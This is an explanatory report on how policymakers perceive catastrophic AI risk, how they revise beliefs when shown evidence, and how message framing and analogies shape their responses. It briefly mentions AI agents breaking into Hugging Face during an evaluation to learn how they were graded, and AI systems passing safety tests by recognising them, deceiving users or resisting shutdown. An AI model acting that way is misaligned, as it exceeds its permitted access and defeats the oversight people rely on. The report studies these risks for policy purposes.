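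Many senior officials may have no view of catastrophic AI risk because nobody has explained it to them. The head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank that briefs policymakers, estimates in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about the subject. The essay also estimates that at least a third of the policymakers CeSIA's head has met at international forums don't know that serious people consider the risk a big problem. Both estimates are guesses from personal experience, and the essay declares a conflict of interest because it argues for more spending on the kind of work CeSIA does.

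The European evidence is indirect. The same essay cites Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. The count does not cover what was discussed.

Officials' exposure to arguments about catastrophic AI risk varies between countries. CeSIA counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026. In Britain, where ControlAI has briefed parliamentarians intensively, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* lists two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. These figures are consistent with the national security survey, which mostly reached people who already worked on AI, whereas an official in a finance ministry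 may not have heard the arguments before.

### Why the subject is hard to take up

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 who were involved in governing AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. Many doubted that governments could cope with a catastrophe. When asked about a big international crisis involving AI, one person who had written AI policy was unsure what the response would be.

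Interviewees who doubted that governments are prepared still found the subject hard to raise. One thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that people working on ordinary risks would find it "too far out". Another hoped that in a few years it would be possible to mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Both were describing how they expected other people to react, so the evidence is second-hand. Several interviewees also moved quickly from distant threats to problems they could fix by extending existing practices. This may be a sensible way to run a department, but it favours risks that departments are already responsible for.

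Lack of time also matters. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same point in a 2025 essay, *Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult* ("eschatological" means concerned with the end of the world). Clark imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing that morning with a war in Europe, a possible surge in prices and a classified briefing on planned attacks. An earnest young researcher then tells the policymaker that something like a god will arrive within two years and may kill everyone.

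Clark's scene is an illustration rather than evidence, but it raises a problem that better wording alone won't solve. If the policymaker acts and no catastrophe follows, few people will know whether the action prevented anything, whereas a minister who builds a flood barrier can point to the water it holds back. The researcher will probably say that the action only gained some time.

### Five pictures of AI

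These sources and accounts of briefings suggest five recurring ways officials think about AI: as a faulty product, a weapon, a race with China, science fiction, and an industry sales pitch. This grouping is an inference, as no researcher has sorted officials into these categories or measured how common each one is. The same official may hold several of these views.

The product model underlies many complaints about AI making things up, as well as MPs' unease about credit scores. Current systems do make mistakes, and governments know how to deal with unsafe products. Jacobson and colleagues, for example, describe a 2019 Idaho law that opened the documents behind pretrial assessment software to public inspection. But unlike a faulty product, which does its job badly, an AI system with the wrong goal might pursue that goal very well, so making it more reliable could make it more dangerous. It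 might also pass a safety test because it recognised that it was being tested.

Officials who think of AI as a weapon have the clearest precedents to draw on. In the national security survey, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. Treating AI as a weapon leads to familiar policies, such as keeping the technology away from enemies and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a weapon has no goals of its own, so someone who thinks this way may assume that AI is safe in friendly hands. Many of the practitioners did not assume this. Among the risks of military AI, 62% ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command in their top three, and a country's own systems could do that.

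The race with China has already shaped policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote it, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Being first doesn't help a country that builds something it can't control, though a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Thinking of AI as a race usually leads to support for speed and fewer rules, but it can also lead to negotiation. Of the practitioners, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

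Treating catastrophe as science fiction is partly a fair reaction to scenarios that leave out the physical steps, but a scenario can resemble a film and still be likely. This view suggests dealing with deepfakes and data protection while waiting for a disaster, or at least a clearer problem. The evidence that officials hold it is also the oldest. It comes from interviews conducted before ChatGPT, whereas most of the practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected human-level AI within a decade.

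The sales pitch model is based on the fact that companies profit from making their products sound powerful. One practitioner predicted that companies would keep manipulating the definition of artificial general intelligence "to create hype for investment". Others pointed out that the government can't test the claims itself, which is a good argument for giving it the staff and equipment to do so. But a company's motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. People can also be sceptical about hype and still take the danger seriously. One respondent thought that people were vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating the risks.

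The same news can fit all five models. Here is how officials might respond to the report that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation (the responses are invented):

| Mental model | Response to the incident | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | "OpenAI ran a careless test and should pay for the damage." | Safety standards, audits and liability |
| Weapon | "Imagine what a hostile state could do with those agents." | Restricted access and stronger cyber defences |
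| Race with China | "If ours can do that, theirs soon will." | Faster development, or a deal with China |
| Science fiction | "It was a software bug with a dramatic headline." | No special measures until something worse happens |
| Sales pitch | "They're boasting about how clever their model is." | Independent testing by government |

Several of these responses are reasonable, but none explains why the agents broke in. The agents were competently pursuing an aim that the people running the test had not intended, which was to find out how they were being graded. No enemy had told them to break in, and they were not malfunctioning like a faulty brake. An official who has never come across the idea that AI can competently pursue an unintended aim can follow AI news closely and still not understand how people could lose control of it.

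### The study nobody has done

Nobody appears to have run the complete mental models method with officials on AI, though existing studies each cover part of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected more than 1,000 open-ended answers, but most of their questions offered a fixed list of options, always in the same order. Such questions can show which threat people choose from a list, but not which ones they would think of unprompted. Nathan and Hyams let people talk freely, but asked mainly about how institutions handle risk, with few questions about how AI might cause harm. Neither project compared the answers with an expert model of the kind Morgan and colleagues recommend, or used them to write a briefing and test it on officials.

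*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), the most closely related study, compares members of the public with academic AI experts. It builds on earlier research that asked people to rate risks and benefits on scales. Such ratings can show that two groups disagree without showing what either group thinks would happen.

Researchers in that tradition have found that people who see more benefit in a technology, from nuclear energy to genetically modified food, tend to see less risk in it. If officials follow the same pattern, those most enthusiastic about AI in defence may also be the least worried about losing control of it. The Institute for Security and Technology has invited other researchers to analyse its data, so they could look for this pattern without running another survey. They would need interviews to find out what the respondents had in mind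 when they put loss of control at 33%.

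## How officials revise their beliefs when given evidence

A briefer can know what an official believes without knowing how new evidence will affect that belief. Several experiments on real decision-makers help show how their beliefs respond to evidence, but most are about climate, schools or local services. The one large experiment on AI instead tested whether legislators' offices look at the evidence at all.

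### Getting an office to look

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got expert information with a fact sheet. Others got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar.

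Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Both figures are relative. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures most in need of information are therefore the hardest to reach.

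"Engagement" here means clicking a link, signing up for the webinar or attending it. A staffer can click or sign up in a few seconds without reading anything, so the experiment shows how to get a warning opened, but not whether anyone understood it. It took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and its stories were about policing and economic rivalry, so an email about human extinction might do much better or much worse. Interest did not depend on party at the time, but Jacobson and colleagues have since traced how AI policy in the states became polarised.

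### Climate negotiators in Paris

The closest parallel to a briefing on catastrophic AI risk comes from climate policy. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people from more than 100 countries at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They describe all 217 as policymakers and more than half as active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, but their table lists 104 negotiators, or 48%. Some of the others may have been campaigners, academics or journalists, since the questionnaire included those roles as options.

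The interviewers first asked how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall into each of four ranges (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C) if countries carried out their pledges. Only 18% of the respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the others' answers. The median respondent put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8%, although the conference they were attending later adopted a target of "well below" 2°C.

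The interviewers then presented one possible path for the world's emissions, along with the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. They randomly assigned each person one of three charts. The simplest showed a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line for the average. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. Respondents then gave their probabilities again, this time assuming emissions would follow that path.

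About 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% did not move. On average, people's second answers were closer to their first answers than to the forecasts.

Policymakers who saw every model's estimate were more likely to move towards the forecasts than those who saw only the box. Adding the estimates takes little effort, but the benefit wasn't very robust. It didn't appear for warming above 4°C, the range that matters most to anyone warning of catastrophe. It was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured the overall distance between each person's answers and the forecasts.

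Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The paper reports 140 students in the main text but 113 in the methods and tables. The students started with similar beliefs to the policymakers but ended up closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and 25% copied the forecasts almost exactly. Which chart they saw made no significant difference, so testing only students would have suggested that the choice of chart doesn't matter. However, the difference between the two groups' reactions to the most detailed chart was only borderline significant in most of the analyses.

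Bosetti and colleagues suggest three explanations for why the policymakers held on to their first answers, but could not establish which was right. One is confidence, which policymakers rated at a median of 5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4 for the students. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident ones stayed further from the forecasts. But confidence made no difference among the negotiators, who stayed further away than any other group. They may have been reluctant, consciously or not, to depart from their country's position.

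The remaining explanation is that some people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The interviewers wanted to know how much the world would warm if emissions followed a given path, but a negotiator who found the path unrealistic may have said how much warming they actually expected. Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone who is not a climate scientist and has no private information should adopt the models' forecast. That is reasonable if the person accepts the path, but someone who rejected it and kept their original estimate did not fail to learn.

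The same confusion could easily arise with AI. The estimates in MIT's survey, for instance, assume no new precautions. An official who expects new precautions should give a lower estimate, and a briefer who forgets to mention the assumption might mistake the difference for stubbornness.

### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance of some AI catastrophe, and a group of experts puts it at 10%. The official gives the experts' forecast a weight of one third, which means moving a third of the way towards it:

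new estimate = old estimate + weight × (forecast − old estimate)

2% + ⅓ × (10% − 2%) = 4.7%

The official has more than doubled their estimate and is still less than halfway to the experts' figure. Psychologists call this conservative updating. It can be reasonable, because an official with good reasons for the 2% shouldn't abandon it just because someone else gives a different number. The same weight applies when an official starts above the experts' figure. An official who started at 40% would come down to 30% after hearing the same forecast, and a briefer who wants officials to understand the risk accurately should be equally pleased with that change.

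If a second, independent group also forecasts 10% and the official again moves a third of the way toward it, the estimate rises to 6.4%. Strictly, the second forecast should count for a little less. A weight of one third on the first forecast means that the official's original view counts as much as two forecasts. After that update, the official's view counts as much as three, so the second forecast should get a weight of one quarter, which raises the estimate to 6%.

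If the second group is only repeating the first group's number, the estimate should stay at 4.7%. This is hard to get right because officials pass information to one another. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes a field experiment in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer arranged briefings for state legislators on pending bills. The briefed legislators became more likely to co-sponsor those bills, and so did their officemates. An official who hears "10%" from a colleague, a campaigner and a newspaper may mistake one forecast for three independent ones.

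If an official starts at 2% and averages in other groups' forecasts, the result will never go above 10%, however many groups say 10%. This is right when the groups are all judging the same evidence, but the answer can be much higher when their evidence is separate. If two groups also started at 2% and each found separate evidence that raised its estimate to 10%, each discovery would multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 5.4, and the two together would raise a 2% chance to about 38%. Officials therefore need to know what evidence each forecast is based on, because two groups that made unrelated discoveries give much more reason to worry than two that read the same papers.

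### When officials move too far

Officials can also give new evidence too much weight. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment before and after seeing the results of two hypothetical studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly made the results better or worse than each person expected. They also varied the confidence interval, the margin of uncertainty around a result.

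People revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals and typically treated results as more certain than they were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical respondent would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1. The respondent's range of likely effects would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

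The size estimates are rough. Only 55% of the answers implied a weight on the new evidence between zero and one, and the others overshot it or moved away from it. Among the 55%, the difference between good and bad news was not statistically significant.

The experiment was about the benefits of aid programmes, and the bad news was that a programme did less good than people had hoped. Nobody appears to have tested whether ministers cling to a low estimate of catastrophe in the same way, so the experiment does not show that officials will underweight warnings about AI for being bad news.

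More encouragingly, respondents who had seemed to almost ignore uncertainty when stating their beliefs took account of it when allocating money. In another part of the survey, they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide confidence intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, and much of that money went to research.

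How researchers present uncertainty also matters. Vivalt and Coville's respondents came closer to ideal reasoning when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. Other officials also seem to find sample size easy to use. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn the results of research, valued larger studies more and updated their beliefs in response to the findings. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred large studies and those from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies, although observational studies are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect.

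Officials value local evidence highly. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation evidence came from their own country. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points.

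These habits make catastrophic AI risk harder to explain. A forecast of extinction has no sample size, and no country has a record of such an event. A briefer can still report how many times a laboratory ran a test, or what an AI system did in a hospital the minister knows. But it would be distortion to let these details make the larger forecast look better supported than it is.

### Unwelcome evidence

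The Paris negotiators may have had positions to protect, but the experiment couldn't show whether this affected their answers. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of politics more cleanly. It surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of all those in the country. The councillors saw made-up figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools, and had to say which school did better. They had to convert the figures to percentages to see that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. A similar test used road maintenance.

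When the suppliers were labelled A and B, about three quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their political views made no difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private", a choice that is contested in Danish politics. In this group, councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly chose correctly 84–98% of the time, compared with 38–61% for those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means processing information in a way that protects existing beliefs.

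In a further test on medical rehabilitation, Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the figures favoured the private provider, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the result and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased. This was mostly because councillors who liked the result got better at reading it, while the others hardly improved. The pattern was not statistically significant when the public provider did better, so it is too early to say that extra evidence backfires, but briefers shouldn't expect it to persuade officials who dislike the conclusion.

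*Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) tested whether councillors would be less biased if they were told they would have to justify their answer to someone who disagreed, a remedy that had worked on other people. The warning made them more biased. Without it, 92% were right when the result suited them best and 57% when it suited them least. With it, 98% and 44% were right. In a related test, councillors who expected to justify themselves spent 21% longer with the information, apparently to build a case. The same warning seemed to make members of the public less biased, though that result was only marginally significant.

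The effect appeared among experienced councillors but not among those elected the year before. Christensen and Moynihan had not planned this comparison, but the result makes sense because politicians learn on the job to defend their positions and face consequences for changing them. It also suggests that a public hearing may be a poor place to show a committee chair evidence against something the chair has already said.

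Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a national survey of US state and local policymakers. Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans and some Democrats. The study compared different groups of policymakers and also tracked changes in the same people's answers. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got almost the same results, which makes an error in the analysis unlikely but doesn't show that other policymakers would respond the same way.

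The two sets of findings are compatible. Lee told people what experts had concluded, while the Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw numbers, which gave those who disliked the answer more chances to make mistakes. The studies also measured different things, and someone can move towards the evidence, as Lee's policymakers did, and still end up far from it.

### When officials move, and why the public is a poor stand-in

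Most of the people in Paris revised their beliefs, Lee's policymakers did so even when the evidence favoured the other party, and the Brazilian mayors were willing to pay for research. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* therefore goes too far in describing an emerging consensus that policymakers are "highly averse to shifting their beliefs". It cites Vivalt and Coville in support, but their respondents often changed their beliefs more than such uncertain results justified.

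The experiments suggest that officials revise their beliefs most readily when they have no firm view yet, when someone states the finding plainly, and when it bears on a choice they can make. They revise less when they are confident, have a public position to defend, or must work out an unwelcome result for themselves. This is an inference from studies that differ in country, subject and method, and no single experiment has tested all these conditions. If it is right, a new legislator who has never thought about losing control of AI should be fairly easy to inform, and a minister who has dismissed the idea on television will be much harder to persuade. The first briefing also needs particular care, because a careless number in it could become a belief that better evidence later has to correct.

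Far more experiments have been done on the public than on officials, and there is a reasonable case for using them to predict how officials will respond. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 cases in which researchers had tried the same experimental treatment on political elites and on ordinary people, and the effects clearly differed in only 12%. But *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found that few of the treatments had clearly affected either group. If neither group reacts to a message, we can learn little from comparing them about how they would react to one that works.

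Guntermann and Lenz therefore looked at the treatments that had a clear effect. Of the 30 that moved elites, 63% affected the public differently, and of the 28 that moved the public, 43% affected elites differently. These percentages are based on few treatments and probably overstate the gap, because choosing treatments that worked on one group favours cases where that group happened to react strongly. Still, they are high enough that a briefer can't assume a message that worked on the public will work on officials. In the Danish case, asking people to justify themselves seemed to help the public but made the politicians more biased.

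## How the choice of frame changes the response

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. The same research on loss of control could reach a minister as a warning of extinction, a national security problem, a story about a harmful chatbot or the case for a new regulator. Each version could be accurate and still leave the minister with a different idea of the problem. Framing experiments on AI have mostly tested members of the public and have measured alarm or policy support much more often than understanding.

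### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

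Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the abstract's description of it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

The method only ranks messages against each other. Someone who finds all of them compelling still has to pick a worst one, so ranking last doesn't show that extinction warnings put people off. One weak message can also lower a whole theme's ranking, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

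They recommend starting with jobs and children, then using public pressure to win testing, audits and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning something like age limits for chatbots. The plan may suit a campaign, but it is a poor way to brief an official. An official who learns that chatbots can harm teenagers still doesn't know how people could lose control of an AI system.

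### Fear and hope

In an experiment funded by Lightspeed Grants, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, compared emotional tones instead of topics. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

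The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles produced more support for a federal AI regulator than the control group showed. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of the study nevertheless states that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation".

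The hopeful article's small lead seems to have come partly from readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation would work, since people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation. Johanna tested only one article per tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results, and warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It is also unclear whether the fear article made readers' view of the risk more accurate, because a reader who moves from "low" to "extremely high" may have overshot.

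A briefer can also make a distant danger concrete without changing the subject. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about their own lives after an event such as a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations and raised support for satellite security by 0.54. In a second experiment, on cuts to science funding, the risk felt closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose by only 0.16, so a risk can feel closer without much change in policy support. A vivid story could also make an official overestimate how likely the event is.

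The table compares the four frames. None of these experiments tested understanding, so the second column is an inference from what each frame puts first.

| Frame | What an audience probably learns | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | How much is at stake, but little about how it could happen | Johanna's fear article raised perceived risk most; existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test |
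| National security | An enemy or terrorist could misuse AI, though perhaps not that a country could lose control of its own system | Messages on weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Near-term harm | AI is already hurting people like them | Jobs and children came first |
| Hope through regulation | Something can be done | The hopeful article had the highest support for a regulator, by a margin that could be chance |

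### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the extinction frame does harm that these tests would miss. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that policymakers used to worry about proven harms such as discrimination. Then, in 2023, AI executives began warning of extinction. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated one of their warnings and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules for AI companies in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

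In a longer AlgorithmWatch paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why companies might like this frame. They point out that extinction doesn't threaten anyone's profits in the near term, since profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Loi et al. say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to "superintelligence" crowding out problems that already need rules. Some legislators agree. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that catastrophe cannot be ruled out.

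According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the argument holds only if talk of extinction increases hype or gives technology executives more prominence, and that in turn takes attention away from present harms. The von der Leyen example shows the order of events, but it doesn't show that the Commission would have defended the AI Act more firmly if nobody had mentioned extinction.

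Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

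The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly did not fall. In every group in the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm. Its text reports only that there was no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes says in a University of Zurich announcement that talk of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

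AlgorithmWatch could accept all of this and keep its main objection, because even if people rate every danger as serious, a committee that holds one more hearing on superintelligence may hold one fewer on discrimination. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

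The evidence on institutions is mixed. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. But President Biden's executive order, announced days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Nobody knows what the summit or the order would have looked like without the debate about extinction. To measure the debate's effect on institutions, a study would need to compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023 across many of them.

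### The word nobody would sign

By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed the statement for ControlAI's campaign about extinction, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports a conversion rate of about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting. The message test, by contrast, suggests that such a campaign should struggle, and the staffers and MPs who first saw the draft statement predicted the same.

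That rate leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, so a 48.5% rate would account for about 80 signatures. Dozens of the 125 signatories apparently signed some other way, and the briefing can't have changed their minds.

The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI, a conflict they disclose. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders. They took much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on their draft, and concluded that it deserves more funding. Signing is public, so the total would be hard to inflate, but an outsider can't easily check the conversion rate.

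The evaluation seems to overstate the campaign's speed. It counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that the briefings and requests for signatures began in September. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 signatures a year to 75, which is still higher than the 45 a year of Zero Hour, the climate campaign that the evaluators consider most similar.

Self-selection matters too, because a peer who accepts a meeting about superintelligence is probably more open to the subject than one who ignores the email. The 125 make up only about 9% of British parliamentarians, and the conversion rate would probably fall if ControlAI briefed the rest.

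The campaign also didn't test the extinction frame on its own. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction a risk worth prioritising, which a signatory can accept without sharing their view. It then says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, that superintelligence is a security threat, and that regulation can "secure the benefits". The statement therefore combines three of the four frames in the table, and the campaign didn't offer half the parliamentarians a version without the word "extinction" for comparison. The results show that some parliamentarians will sign a statement containing the word, but not whether it increased or reduced the number of signatures.

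A signature is a weak test of understanding, so an evaluator could call signatories a month later and ask why an AI system might deceive its users or resist shutdown. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs such behaviour.

### When the conclusion gets lost

An official who understands a warning will repeat it to others, usually in a shorter form. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, using 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets. They argue that ideas lose detail as they spread, and that this can reverse a message's effect. For example, if someone says that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate the industry strictly, people may repeat only the first part, which sounds like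 an opportunity to an investor.

Anthis and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down to prevent extinction, as critical in the decision to start the company. This is one anecdote, and OpenAI's founders had other motives. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure how frames affect AI development.

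The mechanism is still plausible. A forecast interests people with opposite aims, while a call for regulation interests mainly those who already want it. An official who thinks of AI as a race with China could hear the shortened message as a reason to speed up.

Changing the order of a sentence may help. A listener who remembers only the first half of "Superintelligence could arrive within ten years, and nobody has shown how to control it" is left with a reason to race to build it. "Nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence, and one could arrive within ten years" contains the same information but puts the reason for concern first. An official still can't learn from either version which policy to support.

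García Martínez also recommends short lines that parliamentarians can repeat when someone asks why they care. One is "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The line is memorable and corrects a common mistake. It could also suggest that companies aren't responsible for their models, so the briefer should add that companies choose what to train and when to release it.

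### What analogies bring with them

Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, from "brain" to "the new electricity". Maas argues that an analogy is more or less suitable for a purpose rather than simply wrong, and that each one draws attention to some problems and remedies over others. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies. Those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those in public health, but most of them still preferred law and order.

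The comparison with nuclear weapons conveys that the harm could be enormous and irreversible. It also suggests that AI is a narrow military technology that governments can tightly control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that AI has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it costs far more. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that bombs need rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases them. Inspectors might be able to monitor the data centres that train the largest models, but finding every copy of a released model would be much harder.

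Deterrence fits even less well because it assumes that governments control their own weapons, which they would not after a loss of control. Maas adds that proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency carry assumptions about which problems need global rules and whether states would agree to them.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear analogy for clarity, while accepting that no historical comparison captures AI perfectly. That is reasonable in a paper about military AI. In a briefing on the gradual erosion of human control, the analogy would draw officials' attention to missiles when the danger comes from ordinary companies and ministries replacing people with AI.

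The 2023 extinction statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war in the priority they deserve, not in how they work. An official may still assume that they work alike. With both AI and pandemics, a small problem can spread around the world, and waiting for certainty can be harmful. But health ministries can study past outbreaks, while there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Companies also decide whether to release an AI system, and the system might behave well during tests in order to escape later, neither of which is true of a natural virus. AI might also help someone cause a pandemic, so a briefer who mentions pandemics needs to say whether they are an example of harm from AI or a comparison.

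García Martínez prefers to compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to prove that they are safe before anyone uses them. This comparison quickly explains the case for testing, although the conversation can drift into bridge-building. It also implies that AI testers know which failures to look for, as engineers do with a bridge, but for loss of control they often don't. An official who already believes that a regulator approves AI models, as with medicines, may become more confident in that belief. The briefer can prevent that by stating the difference in the same sentence as the comparison.

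### From the public to officials

Officials probably don't rank frames the way the public does. Some officials plan for unlikely disasters as part of their jobs, and a message about employment may end up with the labour ministry. Party may also matter less. In the public test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, but García Martínez expected large differences between British parties and found few. A parliamentarian's background in computing, or experience with problems that require international cooperation, such as the environment, seemed to matter more. This is a campaigner's impression, though it comes from more than 140 briefings.

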